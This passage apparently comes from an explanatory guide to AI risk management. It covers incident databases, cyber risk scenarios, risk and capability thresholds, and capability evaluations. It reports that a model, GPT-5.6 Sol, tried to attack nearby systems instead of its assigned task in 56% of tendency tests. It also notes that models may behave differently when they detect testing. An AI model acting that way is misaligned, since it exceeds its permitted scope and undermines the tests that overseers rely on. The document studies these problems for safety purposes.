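- financial, economic and market controls, such as compensation;
- avoidance and denial, such as rejecting responsibility.

They also added two subcategories to the existing categories, one for investigating incidents and one for training and support. In total, the number of subcategories rose from 23 to 32, or by 39%. The 67% expansion of the original taxonomy that they report is the number of labels the model assigned to new subcategories (9,629) divided by the number it assigned to old ones (14,365).

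The study records what organizations did after incidents but doesn't check whether similar incidents became rarer, so despite its title, it does not measure what works. For disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, it lists both YouTube's apology and its removal of more than 50 channels. Ziosi and colleagues would not count an apology or a denial as mitigation, because neither reduces the risk.

The new categories are still useful to a company planning its response to incidents. Frameworks written in advance cover testing and oversight in detail, but the news articles show that organizations often have to switch something off. Air Canada, for example, suspended its chatbot after an incident that cost it only US$482 in refunds, plus legal costs. Before releasing a feature, a company could ask how quickly it could withdraw it and what customers would do without it.

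### Why counts are not rates

Reports of AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026) in TIME, citing the AI Incident Database. This doesn't establish that AI systems became more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues explain that such a count depends on how much people use AI systems, how often a use causes harm, and how likely someone is to report the harm.

In the invented example below, the number of recorded incidents doubles from 50 to 100 for three different reasons.

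| | Year 1 | Year 2, more use | Year 2, more press coverage | Year 2, more harmful product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 40 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Harmful events | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share recorded | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful events per million uses | 100 | 50 | 100 | 200 |

In the second column, recorded incidents double while the rate of harm halves. Someone with only the database could not tell which column was right. Total harm still matters, because in the second case twice as many people suffer harm, even though each use is safer.

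Mengesha and colleagues found a similar pattern in their study of chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million but fell as a share of the total from 60% to about 33%.

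The estimate depends heavily on figures from OpenAI, including its statement that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied these figures to other companies' chatbots, whose users and safeguards may differ. After allowing for uncertainty, they gave a 58.6% probability to their conclusion that use was growing while harm per conversation was falling. They could not reach a conclusion about cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers do not report failed attempts.

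Self-driving cars are easier to study because California requires companies to report collisions and publishes the miles driven. But Abraham and colleagues found that incidents involving these cars took an average of 170 days to reach the AI Incident Database, so an apparent fall in recent months may only reflect the delay. They had no equivalent of miles driven for deepfakes, so they used the popularity of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is a weak indicator of how many deepfakes people made.

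Changing the denominator of an incident rate does not always make the rate easier to interpret. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that could be because AI became safer or because newspapers published more stories about AI investment.

### What the records leave out

The database's editors warn against reading their totals as measures of harm. They added 109 incident IDs from February to April 2026, according to Atherton's May 2026 roundup, and 148 from May to July, an increase of 36%. Atherton explains in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) that the increase partly reflects what the editors chose to research. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo. Reports of manipulated videos around an election there had prompted Atherton to search the local press for earlier cases. Some new records also describe old events, such as a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021.

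Events that each count as one incident can also differ greatly in scale. Discord's moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and the database records this under one ID. It also gives one ID to a scam in which criminals used an AI-generated image of a missing puppy to demand a vet's fee from a couple in Florida.

Journalists, especially those writing in English, are more likely to report sudden, dramatic events than slow or widely spread harm. A job applicant whom an algorithm unfairly rejects may never learn that it was involved, so no one complains and journalists don't report it. A company that ranked its risks by the number of recorded incidents would put deepfake scams far above unfair hiring, even if unfair hiring affected more people.

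Rare disasters can also be missing from incident databases because they have not happened yet. An event with a 5% chance of occurring each year has a 77% chance of not occurring in five years (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). If the event would kill thousands of people, five years without a record should reassure no one much. Near misses can provide some warning, but only if someone notices and reports them. For harms that have never come close to happening, companies need risk scenarios and tests of what their models can do.

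### Whether frontier developers use the databases

Journalists, researchers and governance companies such as Trustible use public incident databases, but none of the studies above documents a frontier developer using one to choose a safeguard or decide on a release. Developers may consult the databases privately. Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 people who work on AI risk, and 80% said they would apply the proposed methods, though this does not show that they have done so.

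One reason companies rarely contribute incidents, according to McGregor, is that a written account of harm can become evidence against them in court. US courts have begun to treat software more like other products that can be defective. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction. Many companies instead collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as harm.

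Fear of lawsuits is a weaker explanation for why a company would avoid reading about other companies' failures. It might still discourage staff from writing down what they learned, since a note about a similar incident could help show that the company knew of the risk. McGregor recommends that in-house lawyers help turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. Better evidence that a company uses an incident database would be a dated register entry that cites an incident ID and leads to a new test or safeguard.

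## Setting the level of risk that is too high

A risk register entry such as "the model helps criminals attack computer systems" is too vague to act on, because a company cannot estimate how likely the harm is or choose a safeguard without knowing who attacks whom and how. The company therefore turns the entry into a risk scenario, the building block of a risk model. It then sets a criterion for action, which is a limit on either the harm or the model ability that could lead to it.

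### From a category to a scenario

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) builds cyberattack scenarios by combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The attackers come from a scale by RAND, a US research organization, that runs from amateur hackers to the most capable states. There are 560 possible combinations. The paper drops the implausible ones, such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded defense target, and favors attacks that have been common or that AI would make much easier.

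A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), reduced the list to nine scenarios. In two pairs, the scenarios differ only in the size of the target, to show whether AI lets the same attackers move on to larger victims.

A short list like this favors familiar attacks. It could miss an AI agent that attacks self-driving vehicles with a new kind of malicious software, for example. Murray, Barrett and colleagues accept this because they look only 12 months ahead and expect new kinds of attack to be a small part of the risk in that time.

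Analysts also have to decide how finely to divide each scenario into steps. Small steps are easier to match to a test, and they show where attackers usually get stuck. But a detailed list covers only the routes the analysts thought of, while an expert who is asked whether the attackers will get in can consider every route.

The rest of this section uses one scenario. A criminal group uses a language model to break into a company that processes card payments. The group locks the company's systems and demands a ransom, and shops across the region cannot take card payments for a week.

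### The bow-tie diagram

Engineers often draw a scenario like this as a bow tie. The knot in the middle is the event to be prevented, which here is the criminals gaining control of the payment company's systems. Lines connect the knot to its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The team then adds safeguards to each line, on the left to prevent the event and on the right to limit the damage.

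| Side of the knot | Cause or consequence | Safeguard or response |
|---|---|---|
| Left | A criminal tricks the model into writing attack software | Training the model to refuse; a filter that checks its answers |
| Left | A criminal steals a copy of the model and runs it without a filter | Security around the files that contain the model |
| Left | The payment company has not repaired a known flaw in its software | Faster repairs; early warnings from the AI company |
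| Right | Shops cannot take card payments | A backup payment system; clean copies of the data |
| Right | The criminals publish customers' card details | Banks cancel and replace the cards |
| Right | The criminals attack other companies in the same way | The AI company closes their accounts and warns likely targets |

The left half of the diagram works like a fault tree and the right half like an event tree. Drawing both makes gaps easier to find. For example, a filter does nothing about a stolen copy of the model, so that line depends entirely on security. The diagram also shows who has to act. The AI company controls most of the safeguards in the first two rows, but the payment company and the banks control most of those on the right.

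A bow tie diagram can make protection look stronger than it is, because it shows the same two safeguards whether they fail independently or together. Suppose the model's training fails to stop 10% of harmful requests, and the filter misses 10% of the harmful answers that reach it. If the two fail independently, 1% of harmful requests get through (0.10 × 0.10). But if criminals find a trick that defeats both at once, such as writing in code, the figure could be as high as 10%.

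### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

After drawing the scenario, the company has to decide how much risk is too much. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, for example "no more than a 1% chance a year of an attack that costs $500 million". A capability threshold describes what a model can do, for example "the model can break into well-defended systems without human help". As in the earlier ransomware example, better defenses would lower the risk without changing what the model can do.

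Established industries use risk thresholds. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely to one per billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues calculate that a single aircraft in constant flight would take about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. At that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have one such failure about every 333 years.

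British nuclear regulators use two figures for the yearly risk that an accident at a nuclear site will kill a particular member of the public. They normally treat a risk above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, and they do not usually press for further reductions once the risk is below 1 in 1,000,000. Between the two, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

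Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with the nuclear, aviation, food and pharmaceutical industries. In those industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies must show that their products meet it, whereas AI companies mainly govern themselves.

The companies' own policies rarely contain a complete risk threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as a numerical severity and probability. The framework defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but doesn't give a probability. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI says it considers the probability of harm when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, but it still doesn't say what probability would be too high.

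### Why companies prefer capability thresholds

Capability thresholds are the most common approach in company safety frameworks, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that this is mainly because a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk. A company can test its own model before release, but the risk also depends on attackers and their targets.

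Companies may also prefer capability thresholds for a less creditable reason, which is to avoid admitting in writing that they accept a particular chance of harm. A company would be admitting this if it published a limit of "a 1% chance a year of a $500 million loss".

However, a company cannot tell from a capability threshold how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are sufficient. Murray and colleagues add that companies tend to consider each capability separately, although two modest capabilities can be dangerous together. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests combining the approaches by using a risk threshold to help set capability thresholds. The if-then rules that Campos and colleagues propose work this way.

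### OpenAI's three cyber tiers

The *Frontier Governance Framework* divides cyber capabilities into three tiers. The second and third closely follow the High and Critical thresholds in the *Preparedness Framework*.

| Tier | What the model can do | Matching threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give help equivalent to public sources, or material technical help to active operations that use known methods | None |
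| 2 | Give small organizations substantial help by removing bottlenecks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | High |
| 3 | Find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal | Critical |

The *Preparedness Framework* sets out what OpenAI must do at each threshold. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs sufficient safeguards during development, and under the April 2025 version it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. OpenAI uses tests and expert judgment to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed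 a threshold because it could not rule out that it had.

OpenAI describes the cyber tiers as measurable and says they incorporate risk estimates, but the published descriptions give no number of attacks, probability or amount of damage. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises making thresholds specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same conclusion. That would be difficult with terms such as "substantial", "reasonably hardened" and "many", because two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about the tier.

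Tier 1 is also broader than it first appears. OpenAI's examples include help with coordinated campaigns against multiple organizations and advice that lets a campaign last longer. A model in the lowest tier could therefore add to the harm from cyberattacks, especially if millions of people could use it.

### A risk model with invented figures

Applying invented figures to the payment-company scenario shows what the tiers leave out. Suppose criminals attempt two such attacks a year without AI, each with a 1% chance of success, and a successful attack costs $500 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year (2 × 0.01 × $500 million).

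A new model raises the chance of success to 3%, so the expected loss rises from $10 million to $30 million. If safeguards remove 80% of that $20 million increase, or $16 million, the expected loss falls to $14 million. The company has set its limit at $15 million, so it could release the model.

But the 3% is an estimate. The next table changes only that figure and keeps everything else the same.

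| Chance of success with the model | Expected loss without safeguards | Amount the model adds | Expected loss with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20 million | $10 million | $12 million |
| 3% | $30 million | $20 million | $14 million |
| 6% | $60 million | $50 million | $20 million |

The expected loss reaches the $15 million limit when the chance of success is 3.5%, so an error of half a percentage point could reverse the decision. Safeguards reduce the effect of this uncertainty by narrowing the range of expected loss from $20–60 million to $12–20 million. But this assumes that they remove 80% of the increase, which is also an estimate.

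The model might also encourage more attacks. If criminals made four attempts a year instead of two, each with a 3% chance of success, the expected loss without safeguards would be $60 million. Doubling the attempts and tripling the success rate makes the loss six times as large, which a company could miss if it looked at the two effects separately.

An expected loss is also an average that no actual year will match. With two attempts a year, each with a 3% chance of success, there is about a 94% chance (0.97²) that no attack succeeds in a given year. In the other years, the loss is at least $500 million.

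### How researchers estimate the inputs

Attack records are incomplete, partly because victims often keep attacks secret, so researchers ask experts for these figures. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this for one step in an attack on a large company, the development of working malicious software. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated that a criminal group without AI had a 25% chance of succeeding at this step.

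The researchers chose five tasks from Cybench, the cybersecurity benchmark. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one a model could solve, and estimated the criminals' chance of success with that model's help. They had seven and a half minutes to make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half minutes to revise it.

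Seven experts answered all the questions, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood them. For the hardest task, the three remaining experts in one group gave final answers of 70%, 70% and 75%, while the two in the other group both gave 38%.

The groups disagreed about how to interpret the benchmark. The first reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such hard problems would help them greatly. The second pointed out that Cybench tasks are isolated puzzles, while real attacks involve many connected problems, and that few people know how to use a model well for such work. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more puzzles of the same kind would not settle the disagreement. They recommend tests closer to real attacks, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

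The difference matters for a release decision. In the payment-company example, suppose the model helps only with this step. An increase from 25% to 75% would triple the overall chance of success from 1% to 3%, giving an expected loss of $30 million. An increase to 38% would raise it to about 1.5%, giving an expected loss of about $15 million. The five answers are also not fully independent, because the experts heard others in their group before giving their final estimates. Some participants said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had encouraged them to raise their estimates each time.

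The larger study, by Murray and colleagues, covered whole attacks. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to assess one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. The experts estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success at each step and the damage. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They revised their answers after a discussion led by experienced forecasters.

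The researchers then ran a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each input from one expert's range, calculates the yearly loss, and repeats this many times with different values and experts. This produces a range of possible losses instead of a single figure. It shows uncertainty better than changing one input at a time, but it cannot correct a mistake that all the experts share.

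The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined model became more capable. One expert's estimate for attacks with AI was only a third of the starting figure for attacks without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure.

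Expert panels are also slow, and a single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts. They compared its answers with the human experts' answers on the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. When the simulation combined these differences, the two estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

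In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. It was lower in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their ranges were also narrower than those in the estimates without AI, which lowered the average, so some of the apparent fall comes from the method.

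Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, which is sensible because a much smaller difference could reverse the decision in the payment-company example. For now, this kind of model is more useful for finding the steps where AI helps attackers most and the inputs on which experts disagree. Its numerical predictions also make mistakes easier to notice. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage hardly changes, analysts know they have to revise the model, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is hard to prove wrong.

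These estimates could be too low. The simulation leaves out much of the risk from rare, extremely costly attacks, which Murray and colleagues recommend modeling separately. It also assumes that tests reveal the AI system's full ability. If they don't, every scenario that uses the same test results will underestimate the risk.

### The dispute over marginal risk

In the payment-company example, the expected loss was $10 million a year before the model existed. The AI company did not cause that loss and could not remove it by canceling the release. Many developers therefore ask about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline. With safeguards, the model in the example has a marginal risk of $4 million.

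This measure counts only the risk the model adds. If criminals can already get the same help from a free model, withholding a new one denies its benefits to everyone else and hardly reduces crime. A limit on total risk could also be impossible for one company to meet. If criminals without AI attempt a $500 million attack twice a year, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the yearly chance of a successful attack is already about 2%, which would exceed a 1% limit whatever the company did.

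The result depends on the baseline. Murray and colleagues compare attacks with AI to attacks without it. A company could instead compare its model with what is available on the day of release, including rivals' models. That baseline rises whenever a rival releases a more dangerous model.

In the next invented example, five companies have each promised to keep their marginal risk below $5 million. Each company then releases a slightly more capable model, which adds $4 million to the expected yearly loss.

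| Release | Total expected loss afterward | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $14 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Second | $18 million | $4 million | $8 million |
| Third | $22 million | $4 million | $12 million |
| Fourth | $26 million | $4 million | $16 million |
| Fifth | $30 million | $4 million | $20 million |

All five models meet the limit when each is compared with the previous release, even though the total triples from its original $10 million. Only the first model meets it when the comparison is with a world without AI. The total keeps rising because each model gives criminals something new. If the later models merely duplicated the first, their marginal risk would be close to zero.

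A fixed baseline also has problems. It attributes $20 million of expected losses to the fifth company, although blocking that company's release would prevent only $4 million. The baseline also becomes harder to measure over time, because researchers will find fewer recent attacks by criminals who had no help from AI. The risk of a model escaping human control did not exist before AI, so there is no earlier level to compare it with.

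OpenAI uses both a fixed baseline and one that changes as rivals release models. Its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. But when OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from other companies' models. It may also lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards.

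OpenAI attaches three conditions to such a change. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". It also concedes that a rival's release could significantly raise the baseline risk and limit what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve.

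The conditions prevent OpenAI from changing its safeguards secretly or abandoning them completely. But the first condition lets it measure any increase in risk from the level the rival has already raised, and the third requires it only to do better than a company with weak protection. If several companies adopted the same rule, each could relax its safeguards a little after the others did, and the total risk could rise as it does in the table.

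Companies could make this visible by publishing two figures for each model, the increase in risk over what is already available and the increase since a fixed year. The first would help decide whether blocking a release would do any good, and the second would show how far the risk had risen. Someone would still have to limit the total, which no single company controls. In aviation, a regulator sets the limit, and a manufacturer cannot justify a less safe aircraft by pointing to a competitor's.

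## Testing what a model can do

Much of the pre-release evidence on whether a model has reached a capability threshold comes from evaluations. Testers can conclude from a low score that a model lacks an ability only if they tried hard enough to bring it out. A high score may only mean that the test was too easy.

### Capability, tendency and safeguards

Developers use "evaluation" for three kinds of test. Capability tests measure the most a model can do. Tendency tests measure how it behaves when nobody has told it to misbehave. Safeguard tests measure how well protections hold up when someone tries to get around them. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold, it reported results from all three kinds, some alongside results for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

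| Kind of test | What OpenAI tested | Result | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Turning known flaws in V8, a browser component, into working attacks | Astra scored 100% | Good tools and few refusals |
| Tendency | Attacking nearby systems instead of solving a very hard assigned task | GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests, Astra in none | A realistic setting and no instruction to attack those systems |
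| Safeguards | Refusing cyber requests designed to get past the model's training | Astra refused 91.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 59% | Determined attempts to defeat the protection |

A model that refuses to write attack software passes a safeguard test, but a capability test is inconclusive because the model may still be able to write it. A company that confused the two tests might conclude that a model was harmless because it refused reliably. If someone then stole the model and trained it to stop refusing, they could use an ability the company had never measured.

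If a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent runs of a tendency test, its true rate of misbehavior could still be about 3%, or 30,000 cases in a million similar tasks. OpenAI cautions that its own figures describe behavior in tests run without cyber safeguards, not in normal use.

### Designing a capability test

The biological tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show how a company turns a scenario into a score. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, safeguards and known problems, published with the model.

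Evaluators first choose which step of the scenario a test will represent. OpenAI's High threshold concerns models that could give novices enough help to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI hypothesizes that one of the main obstacles for novices is laboratory work, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (know-how that people rarely write down). Its four tests for this threshold therefore use questions about laboratory problems, such as why an experiment failed. If novices fail for another reason, such as being unable to obtain materials, the scores will be much less informative about the risk.

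Evaluators next choose the tasks. For a test called TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves. They then introduced mistakes, described the failed results, and wrote three questions about each procedure. The procedures are not available online, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

The company then sets a pass mark before it sees the model's score. Otherwise, staff who want to release the model could find a reason to accept a worrying score. OpenAI gave TroubleshootingBench to 12 experts and used the 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as the mark. With 12 people, that figure depends heavily on the best two or three. Some marks are based on even less evidence. For three new tests of the Critical biological threshold, OpenAI relied mainly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that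 these marks are difficult to set.

Astra's results on the four tests for the High threshold were as follows. The adjusted score counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Questions | Pass mark | Score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some questions with images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, on published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
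| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

### Drawing out the model's full ability

The company must also choose which version of the model to test and which tools to give it. Suppose testers ask a model to break into a practice system but do not let it run any code, and it fails. With a tool that runs its code and reports the errors, the same model might succeed on the third attempt. Real attackers would have such a tool, so the first result is a poor guide to what they could do with the model. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training.

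*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the model-testing organization METR, found commitments on elicitation in 7 of 12 published company policies. OpenAI's policy is to test with the highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolds (software that helps a model use tools and work through many steps), and a version of the model that rarely refuses on safety grounds. If OpenAI planned to let the public download a model, it would also train the model further for the test, because attackers could do the same. Microsoft's policy is to base its elicitation effort on the attackers' resources in each scenario.

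Even thorough elicitation can miss some of a model's capabilities. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model could do in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. The same model might fail a test in January and pass it in July with better software around it.

When testers can't avoid refusals, they have to decide how to score them. On the 60-question tacit knowledge test, Astra's score was equivalent to 38 correct answers, or about 63%. Counting refusals and partial, cautious answers as correct raised the total to 54, or 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Leaving out the about 16 such answers here would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Either adjustment moves Astra's score from well below the 80% pass mark to above it.

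Counting refusals as correct is cautious, but it can make a model look more capable just because it refuses more often. OpenAI attributes most of the very large rises in some of its reported scores to safety training rather than greater ability. It avoided this problem in several of its tests of the Critical threshold by testing a version of the model that does not refuse.

### Ruling a threshold out

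Suppose a threshold is the ability to break into well-defended systems without human help. A model that could do this could also break into poorly defended systems, which is much easier. If a model fails at the easier task despite good tools and many attempts, it has probably not reached the threshold. If it succeeds, it may or may not have reached the threshold.

A low score on an easy test can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold, but a high score can't show that it has. OpenAI says the same of some of its evaluations. Such a test is useful only while models still fail it. OpenAI has retired two sets of hacking tests that it used for the High cyber threshold, because recent models score too high on them for the results to be informative.

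The argument also holds only if the task is necessary for the harm. Astra scored below the pass mark on ProtocolQA, even after the adjustment for refusals, but OpenAI treated it as having High biological capability as a precaution. This was reasonable because the pass mark was a strong expert's score, and a model could help a novice without scoring that high.

When tests cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, a company can wait for proof or act as if it has. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It began restricting the model's access to networks and tools, paused internal work that did not meet the new security requirements, and monitored every use of Astra as an agent.

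By 1 September, OpenAI had stronger evidence from expert-led tests, in which Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence before acting, staff could have kept using the model under weaker controls for more than three weeks. A false alarm would have delayed some work, which is usually less harmful than leaving a dangerous model poorly protected.

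### How much a score can vary

A test contains only a sample of the tasks its designers could have chosen, and a language model may answer the same question differently each time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate the resulting uncertainty. If a model scores *p* on *n* independent tasks, each marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

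For a score of 60% on 200 tasks, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points (√(0.6 × 0.4/200) ≈ 0.035), so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 67%. If the pass mark is 65%, this score is not clearly a fail, because a different set of 200 tasks of the same kind could have produced a score above the mark. The whole interval would be below 65% if the model scored about 58% or less on 200 tasks, or 60% on about 370 tasks. Companies can do this calculation before the test and write more tasks if they need them.

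The formula assumes the tasks are independent, and often they are not. TroubleshootingBench has three questions about each procedure, and a model that misunderstands a procedure may get all three wrong. If a model always got all three right or all three wrong, the test would in effect have 52 tasks instead of 156. The interval for Astra's unadjusted score would widen from 41–56% to 35–62%, which includes the pass mark of 36.4%. The adjusted score would still be clearly above the mark. Miller gives a formula for cases between these extremes. On one reading test, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was about three times the simple one.

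Asking each question several times reduces the uncertainty from variation in the model's answers. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, averaging four answers to each question halves the variance (the square of the standard error). No number of repeats could reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the questions stay the same. Treating five answers to each of 200 questions as 1,000 independent results would also be a mistake.

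A score's meaning also depends on how testers combine repeated attempts. In ExploitBench, the source of Astra's 100% result on V8, a model makes five attempts at each flaw and gets full credit if one succeeds completely. A model that succeeds in half of its attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success in five (1 − 0.5⁵). This scoring is realistic, since an attacker can usually try again, but it would overstate how reliably the model works on the first attempt.

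Small differences between models' scores need the same care. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for these calculations, points out that one model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Suppose an old model scores 60% and a new one 65% on the same 200 tasks. Treating the two results as separate samples gives the 5-point difference a margin of error of about 9.5 points. Comparing the models task by task would reduce the margin to about 6.7 points if their results had a correlation of 0.5, but that is still larger than the difference, so the new model might be no better.

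These intervals account only for chance, not for faulty questions or for a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### Automated tests, expert assessments and human trials

Automated tests are cheap enough to run on every new version of a model. Software can score hundreds of answers quickly, and other researchers can repeat a test if they have the questions. However, the questions usually cover only a small part of what an attacker has to do.

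In an expert assessment, specialists give the model a more realistic goal and judge what it produces. OpenAI's browser and operating system tests matched the wording of the Critical cyber threshold more closely than any list of questions could. But expert assessments take longer and cover fewer cases, and their results can depend on which specialists run them.

Companies often run simpler tests first to decide where they need more intensive ones. Microsoft's policy, as METR quotes it, starts with tests of general warning signs and requires a deeper assessment of any model that shows frontier capabilities.

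An uplift study measures how much a model helps a person, which neither of the previous methods does. Ideally, it is a controlled trial that randomly assigns participants to work with or without the model. Such trials are slow and costly, especially when the work takes place in a laboratory.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions.

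The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. All the participants had received four hours of training in using language models. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

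The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

These numbers are too small to show whether the groups' success rates differ. Two more successes in the language model group would have put it ahead. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about three-quarters to a 2.6-fold increase.

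The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a difference the trial would have had about a 90% chance of detecting. They calculated afterward that, because so few people in the internet group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Because the interval includes both 1 (no effect) and 2 (twice the success rate), the result doesn't show that the models helped, but a substantial effect remains possible. They put the probability of a positive effect at 85.5%. For the three core tasks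 together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

Some other results were more favorable to the models. In the group with language models, 68.8% of participants completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Those with models finished that task about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. This could matter in a real attack, because people who get further may succeed if they have more time.

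Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures. That fairly describes what happened in the trial, but a company should not treat it as proof that the models could not have had a substantial effect.

The trial also suggests that high scores on automated tests with questions written by experts, such as OpenAI's, may overstate how much a model would help a novice. The models had done well on biology benchmarks, but they often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, and a novice may not notice such an error. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn from video.

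The trial provides little evidence about later models. Participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. A newer model that made fewer mistakes with DNA sequences could remove one of the main obstacles, and people may also become better at using these tools. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. But they also supplied a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so a novice working alone would face difficulties that the participants did not.

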